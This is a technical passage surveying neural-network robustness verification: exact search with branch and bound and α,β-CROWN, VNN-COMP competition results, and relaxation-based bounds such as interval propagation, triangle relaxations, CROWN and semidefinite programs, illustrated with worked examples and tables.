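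An extra constraint, called a cutting plane, avoids all of this work. Once a solver has established that the three gaps in a copy can never add up to more than 0.8, it can impose this limit on all fifty copies, which lowers the first bound to 40. α,β-CROWN derives its own cutting planes from implications it finds during the search.

### Making the search shorter

After a split, the new bound should take account of the sign just fixed. Solving a linear program for each part would do this, but slowly. α,β-CROWN uses a penalty instead. Let s be the safety level, and consider the part where some ReLU's input z is nonnegative. For any number β ≥ 0,

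s ≥ s − β·z

throughout that part, so any lower bound on the right-hand side also holds for s. The solver can then minimize the right-hand side over the whole ball, where the penalty makes inputs with negative z less attractive. For instance, x₁ − x₂ can't be negative where x₁ ≥ x₂, but a bound that ignores the restriction gives −0.4. With z = x₁ − x₂ and β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which is the correct minimum. α,β-CROWN adjusts all its β values by gradient steps and, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, bounds thousands of parts at the same time as one batch of matrix multiplications.

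A solver can also split the input region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN divides a box of inputs into smaller boxes until its linear bounds are tight enough on each. The solver can use the current linear bound to choose which input to split, which often helps, but not always. In the example with τ = 1, halving the input ranges also takes 11 nodes, and all six leaves have a bound of exactly 1, so there is no margin.

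At τ = 0.8, where r* is exactly 0, splitting on signs still takes 11 nodes, but halving the ranges never finishes. There is always a small box in which x₁ and x₂ are both within some δ > 0 of 0.2 and x₃ can be −0.2, and its bound is 0.8 + δ, which is above τ.

Whether it is better to split inputs or ReLU signs usually depends on the number of inputs. Halving each input's range once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2³⁰⁷² boxes for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph. PyRAT, another leading verifier, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLU signs on larger networks.

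A poor choice of split can double the work below it. With lookahead, the solver tries several splits, computes their bounds and keeps the best split. The trials can also settle signs. In the half of the example where x₁ ≥ x₂, one trial proves the part with x₂ ≥ x₃ safe and another proves the part with x₃ ≥ x₁ safe, which leaves only the ordering x₁ ≥ x₃ ≥ x₂. This takes five bounds, while the plain search takes four, so lookahead doesn't save work on such a small network, though it can on larger ones. In July 2026, researchers added lookahead to Marabou and α,β-CROWN and solved up to 57% more instances.

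Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, removes the portion of a part that is already known to be safe and tightens the bounds on what remains. The idea works well on the example:

1. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the bound on g is (x₁ − x₂) + 0.8. An unsafe input therefore needs x₁ − x₂ above 0.2, which is possible only if x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative.
2. On this smaller box, the linear bound on g falls from 1.2 to about 1.07. An unsafe input now needs x₁ above 0.15 and x₂ below −0.15.
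3. On the box that remains, the bound is about 0.89, so the whole half is safe.

The other half works the same way, and the search ends after 3 nodes instead of 11. The α,β-CROWN team reports that clipping can more than halve both the problem size and the total running time when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

### Unstable neurons and network size

An unstable neuron can double the number of cases, while a stable one only makes each bound slightly slower to compute. The number of unstable neurons therefore usually predicts the running time better than the total number of neurons or weights.

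ReluSplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, shows the difference directly. It takes a network and makes some of its stable neurons unstable without changing the function that the network computes. One way to do this uses a simple identity. If a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3, its output is just z, and

z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z).

Two unstable ReLUs have replaced a stable one without changing the output for any input. Ladner and colleagues describe the resulting networks as harder to verify, and the 2026 competition allowed three times as long for them as for the originals.

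Large networks can be easy to verify if few of their neurons are unstable. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGG-16's properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Some of these properties let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves most neurons stable, so the result is weak evidence that larger changes to the whole image would be easy to verify. Two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters were much harder. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN settled 123 of 200 instances within 100 seconds each.

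The comparison reflects more than unstable neurons, because transformers contain nonlinear operations other than ReLUs and the benchmark excludes images that a simple bound could prove safe. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and this benchmark contains few counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

### ACAS Xu in seconds

The ACAS Xu networks have been a standard test since *Reluplex*, so they are useful for measuring the progress of exact methods. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs, and the competition includes 186 questions about them. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, whereas the limit is now 116 seconds per question.

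In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck each settled all 186 properties, proving 139 and refuting 47. α,β-CROWN usually took less than 3 seconds for a proof and about a third of a second for a counterexample, not counting a start-up time of 5.6 seconds. One of its proofs took 12.9 seconds, and eight of the 13 tools failed to settle that property.

Faster hardware explains only part of the progress. nnenum, which runs without a GPU, also proved all 139 true properties.

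### The annual competition

VNN-COMP runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Teams choose one of three machines. One has 64 processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and one GPU each. In 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN used a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Each benchmark's author sets its time limits, which normally may total at most six hours. Teams must fix their tools' settings before they see the final test instances.

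The main track in 2025 had 2,699 instances. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of them, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The percentage is that high partly because two-fifths of the instances involved small text classifiers, with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN settled every one. Without them, the figure is 92%. All 124 unsettled instances involved image classifiers, and 71 of them came from one benchmark on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

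In 2026 the main track grew to 3,373 instances, partly because several harder benchmarks moved into it. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. On CIFAR-100 it settled 160 of 200 instances, up from 129 the year before, though the two years may have used different images. The CIFAR-100 networks have 17 to 19 convolutional layers and up to 3.8 million parameters, and the time limit is 100 seconds per image.

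Vibecheck came second with 3,108 settled instances. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8, and it combines most of the techniques described above. AI agents can therefore already build a verifier close to the best that specialists have produced over many years, at least when the techniques are published and there is a benchmark to test against.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much exact search contributes. SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, tries to prove the property with linear bounds, and stops if both fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The gap in proofs is partly because some benchmarks leave out instances that simple bounds can prove. SuperSimple also scored points on only 15 of the 24 benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, which doesn't leave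 out such instances, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

The competition also includes 3-SAT formulas, the kind used in the hardness proofs. One benchmark converts 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into networks with one hidden layer. In 2026, four tools solved all of them under time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. This doesn't conflict with NP-hardness, since formulas with 100 variables are small for modern logic solvers.

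### Memory and several GPUs

For very wide networks, a verifier can run out of memory before it reaches its time limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. They tried two ways of spreading the work over two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound calculation. It cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB on a network with one such layer. But on deeper networks it has to use cruder bounds for some intermediate layers. The final bounds stayed valid but became too loose to be useful, moving by almost 800 on one six-layer network.

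Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each of the two GPUs keeps half of the weights, and they assemble a complete layer only while they need it. The bounds are identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used this method with branch and bound to complete a proof for a CIFAR-100 network from the competition. This shows the combination works, though α,β-CROWN can already run its search on networks of this size with one GPU.

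During branch and bound, most of the memory goes to adjustable parameters that the linear bounds use for each neuron, and neither method was designed to divide these among GPUs. Adding GPUs also has a limited effect on running time. If every unresolved part has to be split again, doubling the number of GPUs allows only one more level of splits in the same time.

### Where exact solvers time out

Ladner and colleagues also report a much larger experiment on six convolutional networks, all trained to be easy to certify. For each network, α,β-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

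| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, and the timed-out runs used almost 35 days of computing time. Time-outs also make networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard network's from 66.04% to 72.62%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell which network is more robust.

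A larger radius did not lead to more time-outs here, because each network was trained for the radius at which α,β-CROWN tested it. Training for 8/255 constrains a network more than training for 2/255, which makes it easier to verify but less accurate. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained for 8/255 classify about 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 84% for those trained for 2/255.

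The 2026 competition included 60 instances from this experiment. α,β-CROWN had previously needed more than 100 seconds, or had timed out after 1,000, on 36 of them. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and no other tool settled more than 33.

Networks that were not trained to be certifiable can be much harder to verify. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Melis and colleagues have a certified accuracy of about zero. For networks like these, exact methods currently provide little beyond the counterexamples that an attack would have found.

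## Lower bounds that are cheap to compute

When exact methods run out of time, a verifier can use a surrogate bound, which never exceeds r*. If the bound is nonnegative, the network is proved robust. Branch and bound, an exact method, computes such a bound for every part of the problem, so better bounds also shorten its search.

The methods below all use relaxation, replacing the network's exact constraints with looser ones that are easier to optimize over. Every real run of the network still satisfies these looser constraints, so they describe the larger output set that a surrogate bound needs.

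A network may be robust even if its lower bound is negative, because the values that attain the bound may not come from any input, as *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) points out. For the example network with ε = 0.2, one of the relaxations described below gives a bound of −0.2 for the threshold τ = 1, where the network is robust, and −0.42 for τ = 0.78, where it isn't.

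### Interval propagation

Interval propagation finds a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. Let μ be the list of midpoints of the ranges entering a layer, and r the list of their half-widths. For the layer's weighted sums, the midpoints and half-widths are

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The limits are l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and these limits go into the next layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the cost at about two ordinary runs of the network, since each layer needs one multiplication for the midpoints and one for the half-widths.

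In the example network, every difference xᵢ − xⱼ ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so each of the six ReLUs can output up to 2ε. The resulting bound on g is 12ε, three times the true maximum of 4ε. Three quarters of the excess comes from separately bounding pairs such as max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), even though one of the two is always 0.

Interval propagation loses information even if every ReLU is stable. In the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0, −0.5), the largest output is 2.8, but the interval upper bounds for the three active ReLUs are 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4, which add up to 3.2. The first two bounds can't be reached at the same input, because x₁ − x₂ = 0.9 requires x₂ = −0.2 and x₂ − x₃ = 0.9 requires x₂ = 0.2. Interval propagation misses this conflict because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and doesn't track that both depend on x₂.

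These errors accumulate from layer to layer, as *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) illustrates with a two-layer network. A simple case, without ReLUs, is a layer that turns two numbers p and q into p + q and p − q. Applying it twice gives 2p and 2q. If p and q lie between −1 and 1, the results lie between −2 and 2, but interval propagation gives a range of −4 to 4. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed range is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

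Subtracting a rival's score from the right class's score before computing intervals can tighten the bound on the right class's lead without extra computation. Suppose the right class's score is h + 1 and a rival's score is h, where h lies between 0 and 1. Separate intervals for the two scores are 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, which would allow a lead of 0. Subtracting first shows that the lead is always 1. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the last linear layer with the safety level.

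The bound is still often loose on networks not trained with it in mind. It is used mainly in training, where, according to Melis and colleagues, it is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for producing certifiable networks.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

A linear program can keep track of shared inputs because the weighted sums in a layer are already linear equations. Only the unstable ReLUs need loosening. For an input z between l and u, the graph of the ReLU runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing this graph is the triangle with those three points as corners.

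Two sides of the triangle give the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z on the ReLU's output y. The third side joins (l, 0) to (u, u). It rises by u over a horizontal distance of u − l, so its slope is u/(u − l), and the last constraint is

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Interval propagation allows any output between 0 and u, whatever the value of z, which gives a box around the same graph. If l = −u, the triangle has a quarter of the box's area. At z = l, the triangle allows only an output of 0, while the box allows any output up to u.

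The full linear program minimizes the safety level subject to the input limits, the equations for the weighted sums, an exact equation for each stable ReLU, and a triangle for each unstable one. A mixed-integer solver starts with the same program when it lets its binary variables take fractional values. Eliminating those variables from the constraints in the previous section leaves exactly the three sides of the triangle.

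In the example network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper side is y ≤ z/2 + ε. The two ReLUs that compute |x₁ − x₂| receive z and −z, and their outputs add up to at most

(z/2 + ε) + (−z/2 + ε) = 2ε.

The three pairs together give at most 6ε. Setting all inputs to 0 and all ReLU outputs to ε satisfies every constraint and reaches this value, so the program's optimal value is exactly 6ε. This is half the interval bound, because the constraints preserve the link between the two ReLUs in each pair. The link among the three pairs is lost because the program relaxes each ReLU separately.

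The triangles require limits l and u for every neuron. Interval propagation gives the tightest possible limits for the first hidden layer, where each neuron's input is a single weighted sum over a box. In deeper layers its limits can be loose, which makes the triangles larger.

The program also has variables for every neuron, and certifying one image requires solving it once for each rival class. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, considered this impractical with standard solvers, so they looked for a bound on the program's optimal value instead.

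### Bounds from the dual

Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and every feasible solution to the dual gives a valid bound on the original program's optimal value. The best dual solution gives that value exactly, but a verifier can stop at any feasible solution and still have a correct bound.

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, build a dual by turning the network's equations into penalties. For the example network, let dₖ be the difference that ReLU number k receives. Introduce a separate variable zₖ for the same quantity, limited to the range from −2ε to 2ε, and consider

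the sum over k of max(0, zₖ) − μ(zₖ − dₖ).

On a real run, zₖ equals dₖ, so the penalties vanish and the expression equals g. Letting each zₖ vary independently of the inputs can only raise the maximum, so the result is an upper bound on g for any multiplier μ.

The bound is easy to compute because the variables no longer depend on one another. The six differences come in opposite pairs, so the terms μdₖ cancel. This leaves six separate copies of one small problem, maximizing max(0, z) − μz for z between −2ε and 2ε. The maximum is always at one of the two endpoints.

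- With μ = 0, each copy contributes 2ε and the bound is 12ε, as in interval propagation.
- With μ = ¼, each contributes 1.5ε and the bound is 9ε.
- With μ = ½, each contributes ε and the bound is 6ε, as in the linear program.

Raising μ further makes the bound worse again. In a real network, each neuron has its own multipliers, and an optimizer adjusts them step by step. Dvijotham and colleagues' method works with any activation function, and for ReLU networks it recovers the triangle relaxation.

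Wong and Kolter proved that the dual of the triangle program has the form of a network very similar to the one that training uses to compute gradients. A single backward pass through this network, with a fixed choice for its free variables, gives a valid bound, so the optimization can be skipped.

### Passing linear bounds backward

The same calculation can be described more directly as finding a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the safety level on the ball. This description is the basis of the CROWN method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). DeepPoly, another widely used method, belongs to the same class.

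1. Write the safety level as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each ReLU in that layer with a line. A stable ReLU becomes z or 0. If an unstable ReLU has a negative weight, a larger output lowers the safety level, so use the upper side of the triangle. If its weight is positive, use a lower line αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. The result is a linear function of the values entering the ReLUs, and therefore of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat step 2 for that layer, and continue back to the inputs.

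For every input x in the ball, the safety level is now at least cᵀx + c₀, for some weights c and a constant c₀. On an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, this linear function has the minimum

cᵀx₀ + c₀ − ε‖c‖₁,

by the same argument as for a linear classifier. For an ℓ2 ball, ‖c‖₂ takes the place of ‖c‖₁.

In the example network, all six ReLUs have weight −1 in the safety level τ − g(x), so we replace each one with its upper line z/2 + ε. The six values of z add up to 0, so the lower bound is τ − 6ε. The triangle program gives the same bound, but this calculation doesn't need a solver.

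The example has no α to choose, because no ReLU has a positive weight. In most networks many ReLUs do, and the choice affects the bound. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Weng and colleagues use the same lines in their Fast-Lin method. They report that it is 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods that solve linear programs, and that on larger networks its certified radii are usually within about 10% of the radii those methods certify.

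CROWN instead chooses α = 1 if u is at least |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, this raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 26% over Fast-Lin. The average computing time rose from 9 to 17 seconds on one processor core.

Neither rule always gives the best bound. Suppose the safety level is max(0, z) − z/4, with z between −1 and 1, so its true minimum is 0. Replacing the ReLU with αz gives (α − ¼)z, whose minimum is −|α − ¼|. The parallel slope, α = ½, gives a bound of −0.25, and CROWN's rule, which sets α = 1, gives −0.75. Setting α = ¼ gives the exact minimum.

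*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as adjustable and improves them by gradient steps. The bound is valid at every step. These slopes are the α in α,β-CROWN, and β is the split penalty described in the previous section.

The slopes correspond to variables in the dual of the triangle program, so with fixed limits l and u, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound. If the limits can change, optimized slopes can give a tighter bound than a linear program, because the limits in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones. Improving a slope in the second layer can shrink the triangles in the fifth, whereas a linear program's triangles are all fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues report that optimizing the slopes on a GPU is still one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

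Most of the computation goes into finding the limits l and u. The verifier treats each hidden neuron as an output and runs the backward calculation from there, starting with the earliest layers. For a network with m layers of n neurons, each pass takes at most about mn² multiplications, and there are about mn neurons, so the total grows like m²n³, the running time Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN.

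### Squares in place of ReLUs

The linear methods relax each ReLU by itself. A semidefinite relaxation can also take account of how several ReLUs constrain one another. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start by writing y = max(0, z) without a maximum:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities force it to be the larger of the two. The limits on an input x can also be written as a quadratic constraint. If x is between l and u, then x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu, which simplifies to x² ≤ ε² when the range is −ε to ε.

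The remaining difficulty is in products such as y² and yz. Let v be the list containing the number 1, the inputs and the ReLU outputs, and let P = vvᵀ be the table of all products of two entries of v. Every constraint above is linear in the entries of P, so the only nonconvex requirement left is that P equals vvᵀ for a single list v.

Any table P of the form vvᵀ is positive semidefinite, meaning that qᵀPq is at least 0 for every list of numbers q. The relaxation keeps this property but drops the requirement that P equal vvᵀ for a single list v. The result is a semidefinite program, which is convex. For the example network, P has 10 rows and 10 columns, one each for the number 1, the three inputs and the six ReLU outputs.

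Every positive semidefinite table is a table of dot products between vectors, so the relaxation replaces each number in the network with a vector and each ordinary product with a dot product. A unit vector E stands for the number 1, and the value of any other vector is its dot product with E. We can solve the example by hand in this form.

1. The inputs become vectors X₁, X₂ and X₃ of length at most ε, because x² ≤ ε².
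2. Consider a ReLU with input vector Z = X₁ − X₂ and output vector Y. The equation Y·(Y − Z) = 0 places Y on the sphere with centre Z/2 and radius |Z|/2. Its value Y·E is therefore at most (Z·E + |Z|)/2.
3. The opposite ReLU receives −Z, so its value is at most (−Z·E + |Z|)/2. The two values add up to at most |Z|, which is the distance between X₁ and X₂.
4. The bound on g is therefore the largest possible sum of the three distances between X₁, X₂ and X₃. The sum is largest when the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle on a circle of radius ε. Each side has length √3·ε, so the total is 3√3·ε, or about 5.20ε.

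The triangle program gave a bound of 6ε because it allowed all three gaps to equal 2ε. The semidefinite program rules this out, because two vectors of length ε are 2ε apart only if they point in opposite directions, and three vectors can't all be opposite to each other. Its bound is still above the true maximum of 4ε, because the vectors can spread out around a circle, while the actual inputs lie on a line.

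### A tighter bound from the corners

The example network allows a better semidefinite bound, because g is convex and so reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. At a corner, each input is sᵢε, with sᵢ equal to 1 or −1. A gap |xᵢ − xⱼ| is then either 0 or 2ε, and in both cases it equals ε(1 − sᵢsⱼ). So the maximum of g is the largest value of

ε[(1 − s₁s₂) + (1 − s₂s₃) + (1 − s₁s₃)].

We now replace the signs with unit vectors S₁, S₂ and S₃, and the products with dot products. The squared length of S₁ + S₂ + S₃ is 3 plus twice the sum of the three dot products. A squared length can't be negative, so the dot products sum to at least −1.5. The bound on g is therefore ε(3 + 1.5) = 4.5ε, and three unit vectors 120° apart attain it.

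The best arrangement of vectors is the same as in the previous calculation, but a pair at 120° now contributes 1.5ε instead of √3·ε. The gain comes from using the fact that the worst input is at a corner. The argument requires every ReLU to change the safety level in the same direction, which is rare in trained networks, whose weights have mixed signs.

This relaxation is the standard semidefinite bound for the largest cut in a graph, applied here to a triangle. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), bounds how steeply a network with one hidden layer can rise anywhere in the ball and multiplies that bound by ε. Bounding the steepness is a problem much like finding the largest cut, and the paper relaxes it in the same way. On the example network, this certificate is 3√3·ε. The semidefinite program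 depends only on the weights, so a verifier can solve it once for each pair of classes and reuse the answer for every image.

### The bounds on the example network

In the table, τ = 1. The safety level is 1 minus the bound on g, and the last column gives the largest radius at which each method proves the network robust.

| Method | Upper bound on g | Safety level at ε = 0.2 | Largest certified radius |
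|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4ε | 0.2 | 0.250 |
| Semidefinite, using the corners | 4.5ε | 0.1 | 0.222 |
| Semidefinite, for any ReLU network | 3√3·ε ≈ 5.20ε | −0.04 | 0.192 |
| Triangle linear program, its dual, backward linear bounds | 6ε | −0.2 | 0.167 |
| Intervals | 12ε | −1.4 | 0.083 |

The network is robust at ε = 0.2, but only the exact value and the semidefinite bound that uses the corners prove it. The general semidefinite bound falls 0.04 short of proving it. All of the methods are sound, and at ε = 0.08 they all prove robustness.

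The order in the table does not hold for every network. For a single ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, the triangle relaxation allows an output of at most 0.75 when the input is 0, while the general semidefinite relaxation allows about 0.87. Semidefinite bounds gain their advantage when many ReLUs share inputs. For a network with n inputs, n hidden neurons and random weights of 1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues show that the triangle relaxation's bound is at least n²/2, while the semidefinite bound very probably grows no faster than a constant times n^1.5.

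### How the cost grows with depth and width

The time needed for interval propagation grows in proportion to the number of layers, as it does for an ordinary run of the network. Backward linear bounds take longer, mainly because they need a separate pass for every hidden neuron. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) similarly counts four runs of the network for intervals and a number proportional to the number of inputs for linear bounds, which means thousands for a small colour photograph.

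Semidefinite programs take still more computation because they have a variable for every pair of neurons. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the matrix P has 1,285 rows and about 826,000 distinct entries. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the running time of these methods as roughly cubic and consider them impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. The last row of the next table assumes that one matrix covers all layers.

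| Method | Growth for m layers of n neurons | Effect of doubling the layers | Effect of doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | mn² | 2 times | 4 times |
| Backward linear bounds | m²n³ | 4 times | 8 times |
| Semidefinite program | about (mn)³ | about 8 times | about 8 times |

These rates leave out constant factors, which also favour the simpler methods. Interval and backward bounds consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly, while a semidefinite solver repeats slow steps on a large matrix until it converges. Optimizing the slopes multiplies the time needed to compute the backward bounds by the number of gradient steps, but doesn't change how that time grows with the size of the network.

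The extra computation can make a large difference. Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST classifiers on 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The first column below gives the share of images on which PGD caused an error, and the other columns give the share that each method failed to certify.

| How the network was trained | Errors under PGD | Not certified, semidefinite | Not certified, triangle program |
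|---|---|---|---|
| To have a small steepness certificate | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| To have a good triangle bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Adversarially | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The triangle program does well only on the network trained for it. On a typical image, about 20% of that network's hidden neurons can switch between on and off, compared with 75% for the network in the first row. The program approximates each neuron that can switch with a triangle, and the errors add up.

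The 100% figure is partly due to the limits l and u, which the researchers found by interval propagation in all three hidden layers of the adversarially trained network. Tighter limits would have helped the triangle program. But the semidefinite program certified 82% of the images with the same limits, so most of the difference came from the way it links neurons. It needed the limits too, and left more than 90% of images uncertified without the constraints they provide in the hidden layers.

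Some of the images that the semidefinite program failed to certify may not be robust. After a PGD attack, the correct class's score led by an average of 4.5 on certified images but only 1.2 on uncertified ones, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified images.

For networks with at most 500 hidden neurons, the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the triangle program took about 5 minutes. CROWN computes a bound for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one core.

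### Euclidean balls

The backward method has a weakness on ℓ2 balls. Its last step, which minimizes the linear function of the inputs, uses the shape of the ball. But the method chooses the lines for the ReLUs from separate limits on each neuron, and in doing so treats the ball as if it were a box. With n inputs, the corners of the smallest box around the ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

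Suppose a network adds up 100 ReLUs, each with its own input xᵢ, and the inputs lie in the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around 0. The largest output is 10, reached when every input is 0.1. Each input on its own can range from −1 to 1, so the upper line for each ReLU is xᵢ/2 + ½. The terms xᵢ/2 add up to at most 5 on the ball, but the constants add up to 50, which gives a bound of 55.

The total constant can be 5 instead of 50. The ReLU exceeds xᵢ/2 by exactly |xᵢ|/2, and the absolute values of the inputs add up to at most 10 on the ball, so these excesses total at most 5. This lowers the bound from 55 to 10, which is the exact answer.

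SDP-CROWN makes this correction for general weights and centres. Chiu and colleagues keep the slopes from the backward method and use a small semidefinite relaxation to find a better constant. The relaxation has a closed-form solution that adds only one parameter, λ, per layer. In the example above, the constant is (λ + 25/λ)/2. Any positive λ gives a valid bound, and λ = 5 gives the best constant, 5. An optimizer can adjust λ together with the slopes, so the method takes little more computation than the ordinary backward bounds and avoids the large matrix. Chiu and colleagues prove that the correction can tighten a bound by a factor of up to √n.

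SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images tested on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, far too many for a traditional semidefinite program. It took 73 seconds per image and didn't split any neurons. On the same network, backward bounds with optimized slopes certified 2.5% of the images. Adding branch and bound raised this to 5%, and adding cutting planes as well raised it to 6%, taking up to 289 seconds per image.

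A much cruder method also did better than branch and bound on this network. It multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch an ℓ2 distance to bound how far the output can move. This takes almost no time and certified 47.5% of the images. Such a simple bound can only work if the layers stretch distances very little, so the network was probably easy to certify in the ℓ2 distance. The linear methods failed on it because they had replaced the ℓ2 ball with a box, and splitting neurons corrected for this only very slowly.

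## How tight a tractable bound can be

Part of the gap between a surrogate bound and r* can come from solving a relaxation badly, which a better optimizer can fix. The rest comes from the relaxation itself. In the example network, the true maximum of the output g is 4ε. Adjusting the dual's multiplier can lower the bound on g from 9ε to 6ε but no further, so the remaining 2ε of excess comes from the relaxation.

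### The best single-neuron relaxation

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measures how much of the gap a better optimizer could remove on trained networks. It starts with a single framework for the relaxations that treat one neuron at a time. Each of these relaxations lets a neuron's output take any value between a convex function that never lies above the true output and a concave function (one that bends downward) that never lies below it. For a ReLU, the tightest choice is the triangle. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly use one line below the ReLU and one above it, so their bounds are at most as tight as the triangle program's.

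The dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues has the same limit, even though it starts from the exact network instead of a relaxed one. Salman and colleagues prove this for ReLUs and many other activation functions.

To find the best bound that any of these methods could reach, they also had to make the limits as tight as possible. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, and then another linear program for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

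The table gives results for MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each figure is a share of the test images, and every column includes the images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour per image.

| Training and ℓ∞ radius | Wrong under PGD | Not proved robust by the exact solver | Not certified by the best single-neuron relaxation | Not certified by Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
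|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For a good triangle bound, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the best relaxation certified about 10 more images per hundred than the fast bound. The exact solver proved another 27 per hundred robust. No single-neuron relaxation could have certified those 27, however well it was optimized. The last network is different because its training had already made the triangle bound tight. On that network, the exact solver finished on every image, and the best relaxation came within 3 percentage points of the true figure.

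Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest certified radius on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius. The samples are small, and because PGD can overestimate the true radius, these ratios may overstate how much of the gap comes from the relaxation.

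This limit applies to a single bound over the whole ball. Branch and bound overcomes it by splitting the problem into cases that fix the sign of a ReLU's input, which replaces that ReLU's triangle relaxation with an exact linear equation.

### The inputs behind a ReLU's input

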